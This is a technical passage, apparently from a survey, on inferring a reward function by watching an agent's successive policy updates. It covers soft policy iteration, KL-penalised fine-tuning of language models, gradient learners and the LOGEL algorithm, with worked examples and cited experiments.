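Jacq and colleagues tested their formula on a small deterministic grid, with a discount of 0.96 and a temperature of 0.3. The learner first chose actions uniformly at random, then made one exact soft update. Its two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72 under the true reward. The observer received both policies as exact tables, computed r̄ from them, and trained its own policy on r̄. That policy scored 5.68, the best possible score, with an error on the order of 10⁻¹³. When the observer also knew that the true reward depended only on the state, a further step recovered that reward up to a small constant.

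The observer had never seen anything close to good behaviour, and imitating the better of the learner's two policies would have earned it 0.72. However, the test only checks the algebra, because the observer knew every constant and the learner followed the assumed rule exactly. It gives no evidence about how often real learners improve this way.

### Updates penalised for leaving the previous policy

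Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often use a related kind of update. Instead of paying the model for randomness, they penalise it for moving away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference policy. In the simplest description, the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and nothing happens afterwards. The new policy maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_old),

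where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a closed form:

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π\*. The objective can then be rewritten as β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π\*), as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) does. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*.

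Taking logarithms gives the reward:

r(x,y) = β ln(π_new(y|x)/π_old(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratio of the two policies determines the reward up to a constant per prompt. This identity is the basis of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains a language model on human comparisons of responses without first training a separate reward model. An observer can use the identity in the opposite direction, to recover the reward from two policies.

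Suppose a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β = 1. One update raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.232. The log-ratios of new to old probability are 0.841 for the correct answer and −0.159 for the wrong one. Their difference is 1, the same as the difference between the rewards. The logarithms of the new probabilities alone are −1.461 for the correct answer and −0.264 for the wrong one, so anyone who treated them as rewards would conclude that the model was trained to give the wrong answer.

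An observer who sees only the new policy cannot rule out any reward. For any reward r, a model that started from an old policy proportional to π_new · exp(−r/β) and received r would end up at exactly π_new.

The entropy bonus avoids this problem because it is equivalent to a penalty for deviating from the uniform policy, which the observer knows without seeing it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues work through this case for language models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), where the logarithm of a response's final probability equals its reward up to a constant for each prompt.

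Developers can repeat the update, each time using the latest policy as the new reference. The exponents add, so after t updates the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(t · r/β). *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the expected reward approaches its maximum, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. In the limit the model gives only the best responses, so the final policy no longer shows how much lower the other responses' rewards were. Comparing any two policies from the run still reveals these differences, up to scale. The successive policies therefore contain far more information about the reward than the final policy does, which is not the case for a learner with an entropy bonus.

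### Several steps instead of one

When actions have consequences for later states, the penalised update uses the advantages of the old policy in place of the reward. As *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) puts it, the new policy is proportional to π_old · exp(Adv/β). Advantages average to zero under the policy they belong to, which fixes the unknown constant in each state:

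Adv(s,a) = β ln(π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)) + β · KL(π_old‖π_new)(s).

The observer does not need the transition probabilities for this step. The advantages are themselves a valid reward, because r(s,a) equals Adv(s,a) + V(s) − γ · E[V(next state)], which is the advantage plus a shaping term. So one penalised update leaves the same class of rewards as one soft update.

In the two-state world with β = 1, the first penalised update is identical to the first soft update for a learner that starts with a uniform policy. Later updates differ. The soft learner's probabilities settle at 0.586 for going from A and 0.794 for staying in B. The penalised learner's probabilities reach 0.665 and 0.936 with its second update and keep moving towards the policy that always goes from A and always stays in B.

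An observer who mistook this learner for one that follows soft policy iteration would infer the correct values, u = 1 and w = −2, from the first update, but u = 1.82 and w = −3.82 from the second. In this example, a second update can also expose a wrong assumption about how the learner learns.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, examine models that act in several steps, such as assistants that use software tools and talk to customers. They assume that a fully trained model is optimal for its penalised objective and show that its log-ratio to the reference is then an advantage, with the penalty counted in. The reward itself is

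r(s,a) = β ln(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − E[V(next state)].

They conclude that the exact reward cannot be recovered when the environment responds unpredictably, because V cannot be determined from the two policies. The missing terms are again potential shaping, here with a discount of 1. In a predictable environment, these terms cancel along every run, leaving only the value of the starting state. In an unpredictable one, they cancel only on average, because the next state may be better or worse than expected. The log-ratio can therefore still rank policies correctly, but it does not include what a single run gains from good luck.

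### Tests on language models

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compared the two sources of information. They took a small language model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training had raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 28.5% to 51.3%. They then tried to use the small model to improve a larger one that already scored 56.7%. Training the larger model to imitate the small model's final policy lowered its score to about 50%, but using the log-ratio of the small model's two versions as a reward raised it to 63.1%. Two other models also improved, from 48.3% to 58.3% and from 72.5% to 77.6%.

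The final policy reflects both what training rewarded and the small model's limitations, and dividing by the earlier policy removes much of the effect of those limitations. But a higher score does not prove that the log-ratio matches the true reward, since a signal that merely correlates with correct answers could also have raised the score. The log-ratio also lacked the reward's scale, as the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues note that nobody can recover the strength of the original penalty from the two policies, and they had to adjust their own penalty during training.

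The observer also needs the right earlier policy, which developers rarely release. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) makes this point about a smaller model meant to learn from a larger one trained by reinforcement learning. The log-ratio between the larger model and its own starting point is a well-defined reward, while the log-ratio between the larger model and the smaller model's starting point is noisier.

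Oh and colleagues measured the effect of using a wrong reference by training a model themselves on two puzzle games. For each of 64 starting positions, they sampled 128 attempts and used the log-ratio to pick one. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game in which moves always work as intended, they picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference. With a related model in its place, they beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where an intended move succeeds 80% of the time, the choice of reference made little difference, and all versions fell far short of always picking a successful attempt, which would be explained by the log-ratio not reflecting luck.

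A pair of policies can reveal a preference for something the learner cannot yet do. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of routes through a network. One route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point once. On new networks, the log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's picked out the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the trained model itself produced no correct routes. Razin and colleagues prove that, in general, the log-ratio can separate right answers from wrong ones even if training raises the probability of a right answer by no more than a constant factor, so a very small probability may stay very small.

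The title of their paper refers to a weakness of the log-ratio as a reward signal. When they trained models on a general set of preferred and rejected responses, the log-ratio often ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than a separate reward model with the same training. They attribute this to the log-ratio's dependence on exact wording. Raising the probability of one response may not change the probability of another with the same meaning, or may even lower it. The identity holds for a policy that is optimal over all possible responses, but real training adjusts only a limited number of them and leaves the rest to generalisation.

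Practical algorithms may also depart from the identity by design, because the exact update requires Z(x), which is hard to estimate from a few sampled responses. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) study the effect of replacing β ln Z(x) with the average reward, a shortcut used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. They prove that this adds a second penalty on large changes in probability, so the log-ratio no longer rises in proportion to the reward.

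In their formulas, the distortion depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose β = 0.01 and the reward for a correct answer is 1 higher than for a wrong one. If the model answers correctly half the time, an observer who trusted the simple identity would estimate the difference at about 0.51. If it answers correctly one time in ten, the estimate would be about 0.12. The observer would still rank the better response to each prompt higher, but correct answers would appear to matter much less on hard prompts than on easy ones.

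## A learner that follows the gradient

A soft policy iteration learner recomputes its whole policy at every update, and one update is enough to narrow its reward to a shaping class. Many other learning algorithms describe the policy with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and each update moves these a little in the direction that most increases the expected return. If the learner has few parameters, one update reveals little about the reward, and a second can reveal more.

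Giorgia Ramponi, Gianluca Drappo and Marcello Restelli study this learner in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*. They chose it because many successful algorithms follow the gradient, and they cite some evidence that human learning is similar. They also wanted to drop Jacq and colleagues' assumption that each policy is better than the one before. A gradient learner that takes too large a step can end up with a worse policy, but an observer who knows the update rule can still infer the reward from that step. Their example is a driver learning a new circuit, who shows an observer what to avoid by getting into dangerous situations that an expert would not.

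### From parameter changes to equations

Let θ be the list of the learner's d parameters and J(θ) the expected return of the policy they describe. The gradient ∇J(θ) lists how fast the return rises with each parameter. The learner's update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ · ∇J(θₜ),

where ηₜ is the step size, also called the learning rate. Ramponi and colleagues first assume that the observer knows every θₜ and ηₜ. (Their full algorithm, LOGEL, estimates both from the learner's actions.)

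They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of q known features:

r(s,a) = ω₁φ₁(s,a) + … + ω_q φ_q(s,a).

A feature might be 1 in one region of a map and 0 elsewhere, so its weight is the reward for being in that region. The observer knows the features and has to find the weights ω.

Let ψᵢ(θ) be the expected discounted total of feature i under the policy. The return is then ω₁ψ₁(θ) + … + ω_qψ_q(θ), which is linear in the weights, so its gradient is linear in them too. Write Gₜ for the Jacobian at update t, a table with d rows and q columns that lists how fast each ψᵢ rises with each parameter. The update becomes

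θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = ηₜ Gₜ ω.

The Jacobian depends on the policy, the features and the transition probabilities, but not on the reward, so the observer can compute it. Each parameter's change then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, and m updates give md equations.

When the equations do not agree exactly, the observer can look for the weights that come closest to satisfying all of them. Write Δₜ for θₜ₊₁ − θₜ. Least squares minimises

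Σₜ ‖Δₜ − ηₜGₜω‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives Σₜ ηₜGₜᵀ(Δₜ − ηₜGₜω) = 0, and solving for the weights gives

ω̂ = (Σₜ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ (Σₜ ηₜ GₜᵀΔₜ).

### When the equations have only one solution

This formula works only if the matrix in the first bracket, H, has an inverse. For any list of weights v, the number vᵀHv equals Σₜ ηₜ²‖Gₜv‖², which is zero only if Gₜv = 0 at every update. So H has an inverse exactly when no nonzero v is mapped to zero by every Jacobian Gₜ. This is the same as requiring the matrix formed by stacking the Jacobians on top of each other to have full column rank.

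The paper states this condition differently. The published lemma requires the inverse of H to have full rank, which presupposes that the inverse exists. The preprint requires the sum of the Jacobians, weighted by step size, to have full rank. If that sum has full column rank, the stack does too, but the stack can have full column rank when the sum does not. For example, with one parameter and two features, each Jacobian is a single row of two numbers. Their sum is also a single row, so it cannot determine two weights, whereas two stacked rows can.

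Shaping always produces invisible directions. If some weights v turn the features into a pure shaping term, every policy has the same return under v, so Gₜv = 0 at every update. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares shaping to a conservative force, for which the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route. The paper also proves a converse, that a reward is a shaping term if its discounted total along an infinite path depends only on where the path starts.

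An observer who allows a separate weight for every state and action therefore never gets a unique answer. With n states and k actions, the stacked Jacobians have rank at most n(k − 1), the same count as for a converged soft policy. To get a unique answer, the observer has to choose features that cannot combine into a shaping term. In the two-state world, a feature for leaving A, with weight u, and a feature for leaving B, with weight w, meet this condition.

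An observer also cannot recover rewards in states that the learner cannot reach, whether from its updates or from samples of its actions. If the step size is unknown, the observer cannot recover the scale of the reward either, because only the product of ηₜ and ω appears in the equations. An unknown temperature has the same effect for a soft learner.

The features are another assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, on the grounds that good features are hard to choose and a poor choice can bias the inferred reward towards certain states and actions. But a more flexible model does not remove the ambiguity caused by shaping.

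### One parameter for each state and action

Suppose the two-state learner has four parameters, θ(s,a), and chooses actions in proportion to exp(θ(s,a)). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient for policies of this form. In the notation used here, it is

∂J/∂θ(s,a) = N(s) · π(a|s) · Adv(s,a),

where N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s.

If the learner starts in A or B with equal probability and tosses a fair coin to choose between staying and going, its discounted visits sum to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, one for each state. Each gradient entry is then half the advantage. With a step size of 1, the parameter for going in A rises by 0.0625 and the one for staying falls by the same amount. In B, the parameter for staying rises by 0.3125 and the one for going falls by 0.3125.

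Doubling these changes gives the advantages: 0.125 for going in A, 0.625 for staying in B, and the negatives of these for the other two actions. The advantages are themselves a member of the reward's shaping class, so the observer can put them straight into the definitions of u and w:

u = 0.125 + 2(0.125) + 0.625 = 1

w = −0.625 − 2(0.625) − 0.125 = −2.

One update therefore determines the reward up to shaping, and later updates cannot narrow it further. The same is true in any environment if the learner has a parameter for every state and action, visits every state, and gives every action a positive probability.

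This learner's finished policy reveals much less about the reward than a single early update does. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* points out that the best policy for such a learner is deterministic, and that the learner reaches it only as its parameters go to infinity. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gap to the best return shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. In the limit, the two-state learner always goes in A and always stays in B, which narrows the reward only to the wedge u ≥ 0 and w ≤ −u/2.

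The updates also become less useful as learning goes on, because the gradient contains the factor π(a|s). Suppose the learner now goes from A and stays in B 99% of the time. The advantage of leaving B is −1.48, but the parameter for leaving falls by only 0.022 in one update. To recover the advantage, the observer has to divide this change by 0.0149, the number of visits times the probability of leaving. An error of 0.01 in the measured change would therefore alter the inferred advantage by 0.67, compared with 0.02 at the first update.

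### One parameter for both states

The learner now has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of going, which applies in both states. If p is the probability of going, then θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). The learner cannot learn to go in A and stay in B, because any update that makes it more likely to leave A also makes it more likely to leave B. It always starts in A. Its initial probability of going is 1/2 (θ = 0), and its step size is 10.

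With the rewards for staying shaped to zero, its return is u times the expected discounted number of departures from A, plus w times the number from B. These numbers are p(1 + p)/(0.5 + p) and p²/(0.5 + p). Differentiating with respect to θ gives

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) · [(1 + x)u + (1 − x)w], where x = 1/(1 + 2p)².

The learner has to leave A before it can leave B. The less it moves, the larger x is and the more its return depends on u relative to w. Updates from different policies therefore give different equations. The observer gets the equation for each update in the next table by dividing the change in θ by 10p(1 − p).

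| Update | p before | Change in θ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0 to −0.625 | 1.25u + 0.75w = −0.25 |
| Second | 0.349 | −0.625 to −0.531 | 1.347u + 0.653w = 0.041 |
| Third | 0.370 | −0.531 to −0.554 | 1.330u + 0.670w = −0.010 |

A line of possible rewards satisfies the first equation, including u = −0.2 and w = 0, under which the learner should never leave A. Only u = 1 and w = −2 satisfy both equations. So the second update adds information about the reward here, which it does not do for a soft policy iteration learner or a gradient learner with a parameter for every state and action.

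When the equations have no unique solution, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights, which always produces an answer. After the first update here, a very small penalty would give u = −0.15 and w = −0.09. This is the point on the line closest to zero, and its u has the wrong sign.

The third update adds no information about u and w, but it is the observer's first chance to catch a wrong assumption. Two different equations in two unknowns always have a solution, so an observer who assumed a discount of 0.9 could fit the first two updates perfectly. With the resulting reward, θ should fall by 0.046 in the third update, but it falls by 0.023.

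### What this learner's final policy reveals

The learner's updates stop when the bracket in the gradient is zero. For the true reward this happens at p = 0.366, where x = 1/3 and the equation becomes

2u + w = 0.

The restricted learner's final return is 0.268, whereas the best policy would earn 1. An observer who did not know about the restriction could mistake this policy for a converged soft policy with a temperature of 1 and wrongly infer that u = w = −0.55, as if the reward favored staying in each state.

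An observer who does know about the restriction gets one equation with zero on the right-hand side, which can't determine the reward's scale and is satisfied even by a reward of zero. The same problem arises in control engineering when the observed controller is already optimal. In *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (2018), the observer stacks measurements from different times until they meet a rank condition, and also has to assume that one reward weight is known, which rules out the zero solution and sets the scale. If the learner is still updating its parameters, the observer can recover the scale without that assumption, because the parameter changes make the right-hand side nonzero.

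Watching the updates adds little in this example if the observer assumes that the learner has converged to a maximum of its return rather than a minimum. In that case, 2u + w = 0 also implies that u is positive, so the observer knows u and w up to a common positive factor, which is enough to rank every policy. The updates add only the scale, and only if the observer knows the step size. They could help more in a larger world with more unknowns, because a learner with one parameter still gives only one equation when it converges, while each earlier update can supply another.

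An observer can also find the ratio w/u before the learner has converged. If the observer knows that the step size is constant but not its value, the first two updates give w/u = −2. If the step sizes vary in unknown ways, the directions of the updates still bound the ratio. The parameter first falls and then rises, so the bracket is negative at p = 0.5 and positive at p = 0.349. Therefore u is positive and w lies between −2.06u and −1.67u.

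Some researchers use the same parameter changes to reconstruct the return as a function of the parameters, without explaining it by features. The observer in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) divides each change by the step size to get a noisy gradient. It then uses these gradients to guide a random search through the parameter values, giving more weight to gradients measured near the search's current position. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the observer's own step size constant so that its estimate can follow a reward that changes over time. Neither method needs a Jacobian, but the reconstructed return function covers only policies that the learner can express. For the one-parameter learner, it would show that the return peaks at θ = −0.55,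 but not that going in A and staying in B would be better still.

### Equations that are nearly parallel

Two equations can determine two unknowns in principle but do so poorly in practice. On a plane with axes u and w, each equation is a line, and the reward is the point where the lines cross. If the lines are almost parallel, a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way.

Suppose the observer of the one-parameter learner overestimates the right-hand side of the second equation by 0.01. Combining it with the first equation gives u = 1.04 and w = −2.06. Now suppose the observer missed the first update and has to combine the second equation with the third. The policies before these two updates are much closer together, with p at 0.349 and 0.370, so the lines are more nearly parallel. The same error in the third equation gives u = 0.81 and w = −1.60.

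The ratio w/u stays close to −2 in both cases, so most of the error is in the scale. Near the learner's final policy, every equation is close to 2u + w = 0, which determines the ratio well but the scale poorly. An observer who only wants to rank policies can tolerate an error in scale. In other environments, however, an error in the poorly determined direction could change the ranking.

The condition number measures how serious the problem is. It is the ratio of the stacked Jacobian's response to a weight change in the most visible direction to its response to an equal change in the least visible one. It is 22 for the first two updates and 131 for the second and third. Ramponi and colleagues prove an error bound for one update that grows with the condition number and applies only if the Jacobian's relative error is smaller than one divided by that number. If the same requirement applied to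 these pairs of updates, the observer would have to know the stacked Jacobian to within about 4% for the first pair and 0.8% for the second.

### When the observer has to estimate the Jacobian

Computing Gₜ exactly requires the transition probabilities. In practice, Ramponi and colleagues expect the observer to estimate it from sample runs of each policy, still knowing the parameters. With n runs from each of m policies, they prove that with high probability the error in the weights is at most a constant times

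(M/λ) · √(dq · ln(2/δ)/(2n)) · (√(ln(dq)/m) + √(dq)).

Here M bounds the size of the Jacobians, δ controls the probability that the bound fails, and λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the stacked estimate multiplied by its own transpose. A small λ means that some combination of weights barely affects the learner's updates.

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the whole expression. More updates shrink only the first term in the last bracket. The other term, √(dq), does not depend on m, and it is larger even after a single update because dq is always greater than ln(dq). With 20 parameters and 5 features, the bracket is 12.1 after one update and never falls below 10. More updates can still help by raising λ. For the one-parameter learner, λ is zero after one update if the Jacobian is exact, and further updates raise it.

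Ramponi and colleagues attribute the remaining term to a bias from errors in the estimated gradient. A case with one parameter and one weight shows how this bias arises. Suppose the true weight is 1, the true Jacobian is 1 at every update, and the step size is 1, so the parameter always rises by 1. The observer's estimate of the Jacobian is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The estimate is right on average, but least squares divides by the average of its square, which is (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25. The inferred weight therefore tends to 1/1.25 = 0.8. Observing more updates does not correct this error, but estimating each Jacobian more accurately does.

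### The grid-world test

Ramponi and colleagues tested this on a grid with five areas, whose rewards were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The learner started in a corner and returned there whenever it reached the area with reward 0. It estimated its gradient from sample runs using G(PO)MDP, a standard method. The observer knew the learner's parameters and estimated the Jacobians from runs. The researchers rescaled the true and inferred weights to the same length before comparing them, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

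In one version, the observer saw a single update and 5 to 50 runs. With enough runs, it recovered the weights from that one update. In the other version, the observer saw 2 to 10 updates but only five runs of 20 steps from each policy. It again recovered the weights, with errors of roughly 0.1 or less on a scale where opposite rewards differ by 2. The researchers conclude that the bias in their theorem does not seem to affect the result in practice.

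The rescaling weakens this conclusion because it would completely remove a bias that shrank every weight by 20%, as in the one-weight case. The test can detect only biases that change the weights relative to each other.

The remaining errors are also hard to interpret because of shaping. If the five areas cover the whole grid, raising all five weights by the same amount adds a constant to the reward, which an observer cannot detect even from exact gradients. An observer with perfect Jacobians who chose the smallest weights that fit would be wrong by 0.4 on every weight. This error, about 0.1 after rescaling, would not change the ranking of policies.

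A learner that estimates its gradient from sample runs may still reveal something about shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that individual steps can carry nonzero shaping rewards even though the discounted total is the same for every policy. In a deterministic world, a positive g(A) pushes such a learner to repeat whatever it happened to do in A. These pushes cancel on average, but not in a small batch of runs. An observer that has the same runs and knows how the learner estimated its gradient can compute the exact sampled Jacobian behind each update. The equations then hold without error, and enough of them could determine even the part of the reward that can't be recovered from exact gradients.

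## Soft and gradient learners seen only through their actions

An observer who sees only states and actions has to estimate the policies before it can infer the reward. For a soft learner, the reward formulas use logarithms of probabilities, and a small error in a small probability causes a large error in its logarithm. If the learner takes an action with probability p and the observer sees n visits to the state, the estimate of ln p has a standard error of about √((1−p)/(np)). With 10,000 visits, the standard error is about 0.02 for an action the learner takes 20% of the time and 0.32 for one it takes 0.1% of the time.

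### The cost of rare actions

At a temperature of 0.1, the two-state learner almost never leaves B. Suppose it starts by choosing between its two actions with equal probability in each state, and the observer knows this. After one soft update, the learner leaves B on 3.7 visits in a million. Once it has converged, it leaves on 0.31 visits in a million, so the observer needs about twelve times as many visits to see one departure.

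The whole cost of inferring the reward does not differ by a factor of twelve, however. Let a be the temperature times the log-odds of going in A after the first update, and b the temperature times the log-odds of staying in B. Then a = 0.75u + 0.25w and b = −0.25u − 0.75w, which gives

u = 1.5a + 0.5b

w = −0.5a − 1.5b.

The observer can estimate b only by seeing the learner leave B, and any error in b affects both u and w. At convergence, however, the formula for u depends mainly on how often the learner stays in A (about 0.7% of the time) and does not involve departures from B. The table gives the number of visits to each state the observer would need.

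| | After the first update | At convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of visits to B per departure | 268,000 | 3.3 million |
| Visits for a standard error of 0.01 in w | 60 million | 330 million |
| Visits for a standard error of 0.01 in u | 6.7 million | 60,000 |

Estimating w takes about a fifth as many visits from the first update as from the converged policy, but estimating u takes about 110 times as many. An observer with access to both policies would do best to estimate u from the converged policy and then solve for w from the first update, which would take about 48 million visits.

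This saving depends on seeing the first update. After the second, the learner leaves B on only 2.9 visits in ten million, slightly less often than at convergence. The saving also disappears at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1, estimating w with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,400 visits to each state after the first update and 1,000 at convergence.

Small steps are the greater problem for a gradient learner. The two-state learner with one parameter for each state and action is an example. If its step size is 1 and the observer has to estimate the policies before and after the first update, a standard error of 0.1 in u takes about 8,000 visits to each state under each policy. With a step size of 0.1, the policy changes by a tenth as much but the sampling noise stays the same, so the observer needs about 800,000 visits.

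Sampling also makes wrong assumptions harder to detect. If an observer of the soft learner at temperature 1 wrongly assumed a discount of 0.9, they would infer 7.00 from the first update and 6.21 from the second for a quantity that should not change. They would need about 2,700 visits to each state under each policy for this gap to reach two standard errors. The values inferred from the second and third updates differ by only about 0.002, and detecting that difference would take hundreds of millions of visits.

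Estimated policies are rarely consistent with one fixed reward, even when every assumption is right. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem for a soft agent that acts for a limited number of steps and whose reward may change from step to step. With an exact policy, they find the reward that changes least often by solving linear equations. If they have only a finite-sample estimate, they relax the equations to allow for estimation error.

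### From batches of actions to a soft learner's reward

Jacq and colleagues designed an algorithm for an observer who receives one batch of states and actions from each policy. The observer knows where one policy ends and the next begins, and assumes that the learner follows soft policy iteration. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit a policy π̂ₖ to each batch by maximising the probability of the observed actions, with a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy. The bonus keeps the estimates from becoming too deterministic and is separate from the learner's own entropy bonus.
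2. For each pair of consecutive policies, train a function ρₖ(s) to predict ln π̂ₖ(a|s) − ln π̂ₖ₊₁(a|s) for the actions in batch k. Its best prediction in each state is the average of this difference, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the inversion formula needs.
3. Fit one more policy to the last batch and use its logarithm as a first guess at the reward. This guess would be right, up to scale and shaping, if the learner had already converged.
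4. Compute α ln π̂ₖ₊₁(a|s) + αγρₖ(s′) for every observed step from s to s′. Then adjust the reward r(s,a), together with a separate potential fₖ for each update, so that r(s,a) + fₖ(s) − γfₖ(s′) matches these targets as closely as possible.

Each update needs its own potential because the inversion formula returns the reward with a different shaping each time. All the updates share the same reward, so the last step can average out some of the sampling error. Jacq and colleagues found that the first guess matters in large environments, where fitting the targets directly gave rewards that did not generalise to new states.

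The entropy bonus in the first step determines what the observer infers about actions that never appear in the sample. If a state has two actions and the learner always takes the same one in the sample, the fitted probability of the other is about exp(−1/λ), however many visits the sample contains. With λ = 0.1, this is 4.5 in 100,000. If the sample never shows the learner at temperature 0.1 leaving B after the first update, the observer would compute α ln π̂ = −1.0 for that action, a value determined entirely by λ, when the true value is −1.25.

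### Tests of the soft method

Jacq and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the grid world they had used to check their exact formula. The observer received 1,000 state–action pairs after each update and assumed a temperature of 0.7, although the true value was 0.3. For a soft policy iteration learner, this error would only change the scale of the reward.

They also tried three learners that violate the model's assumptions. Soft value iteration improves its estimates of Q without fully evaluating each policy. Q-learning adjusts its estimates after each step, and here it chose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). For the third, they generated a series of policies without any learning, by moving in random steps from the uniform policy towards the optimal one. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the best possible score is 5.68.

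| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer outscored every learner except the one using Q-learning, where the difference is well within the noise. These scores measure whether the inferred reward is useful for training, which is a weaker property than being correct up to shaping. In the two-state world, for example, an observer trained with u = 1 and w = −100 would behave perfectly in the limit of no randomness, although the true w is −2. The result for random improvements also illustrates this distinction. Those policies did not come from soft updates for any fixed reward the researchers had chosen, but they contained a growing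 share of optimal behaviour, which may be enough to infer a useful reward.

The second set of tests used four simulated robots from a standard benchmark. The learners trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The observer inferred a reward from 2,048 state–action pairs per selected policy, then trained on that reward for 2 million steps, starting from a copy of the learner's last observed behaviour. Scores were scaled so that the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. The observer reached 1.54 ± 0.11 on Reacher (a robot arm), 1.40 ± 0.25 on Half Cheetah and 1.53 ± 0.60 on Ant.

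On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored −0.99 ± 0.78, far worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the robot fell so often early in training that the observer took falling for something the learner wanted. A fall ends the run, and when a learner can end a run, even adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy. For example, if the inferred reward were negative on most steps, falling early would limit the total penalty.

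For comparison, Jacq and colleagues quote scores between 0.80 and 1.15 on Half Cheetah and Ant for two methods that infer a reward from finished behaviour. Those scores come from other papers, where the demonstrators were close to optimal and left little room for improvement, whereas Jacq and colleagues stopped their learners early. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that watching the updates helped, since an observer who saw only the last batch might also have outperformed an unfinished learner.

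### LOGEL: cloning, then alternating

Ramponi and colleagues extend their method for gradient learners to an observer who knows neither the policy parameters nor the learning rates. Ideally, the observer would choose the initial parameters, learning rates and reward weights together to make all the observed actions as likely as possible, but this is impractical because each policy depends on all the gradients before it. Their algorithm, LOGEL, therefore splits the problem into two parts.

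LOGEL first clones each policy by finding the parameters θ̂ₜ that make that policy's actions most likely. It then uses the differences between consecutive estimates, Δ̂ₜ = θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θ̂ₜ, in place of the true parameter changes. It also estimates each Jacobian Ĝₜ from the same runs.

It then alternates between two least-squares problems. With the learning rates ηₜ held fixed, it solves for the weights ω by the formula for known parameters. With the weights held fixed, it sets each learning rate to

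η̂ₜ = max(ε, gₜᵀΔ̂ₜ / gₜᵀgₜ), where gₜ = Ĝₜω

and ε is a small positive number. The fraction is the step length at which moving along gₜ comes closest to the observed change. LOGEL repeats the two calculations until the answers settle.

An observer who doesn't know the learning rates loses more than the scale of the reward. For the two-state learner with a single parameter, the observer can only bound the ratio w/u, however many updates they see. With several parameters, an update also has a direction in parameter space, which contains information about the weights even if its length does not.

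Cloning also assumes that different parameters give different policies. This assumption fails even for the learner with one parameter per state and action, because adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged. Exact gradient steps keep the sum of those parameters constant, so the observer can choose one setting by fixing the sum. A neural network has many more parameter settings that give the same policy, and there is no equally simple way to choose among them.

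For a single update with a known learning rate of 1, Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

((M + M_S² · M_R)/σ) · √(ln(2/δ)/(nη)).

Here n is the number of runs, and M, M_S and M_R bound the estimated Jacobian, the state features and the reward features, respectively. The number η measures how well the visited states cover the state features. The smallest singular value of the true Jacobian, σ, measures how strongly the parameters respond to the combination of weights that affects them least. The theorem assumes that actions follow a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state features.

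The proof adds up two sources of error. Cloning introduces small errors in θ̂ₜ and θ̂ₜ₊₁, and therefore in their difference. The Jacobian is wrong because the observer has few runs and evaluates the gradient at the cloned parameters. Setting the learning rate to 1 obscures how small steps amplify the cloning error. If the true rate were 0.01, the observer would have to divide that error by 0.01, making its effect on the weights 100 times larger.

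### LOGEL against the soft method

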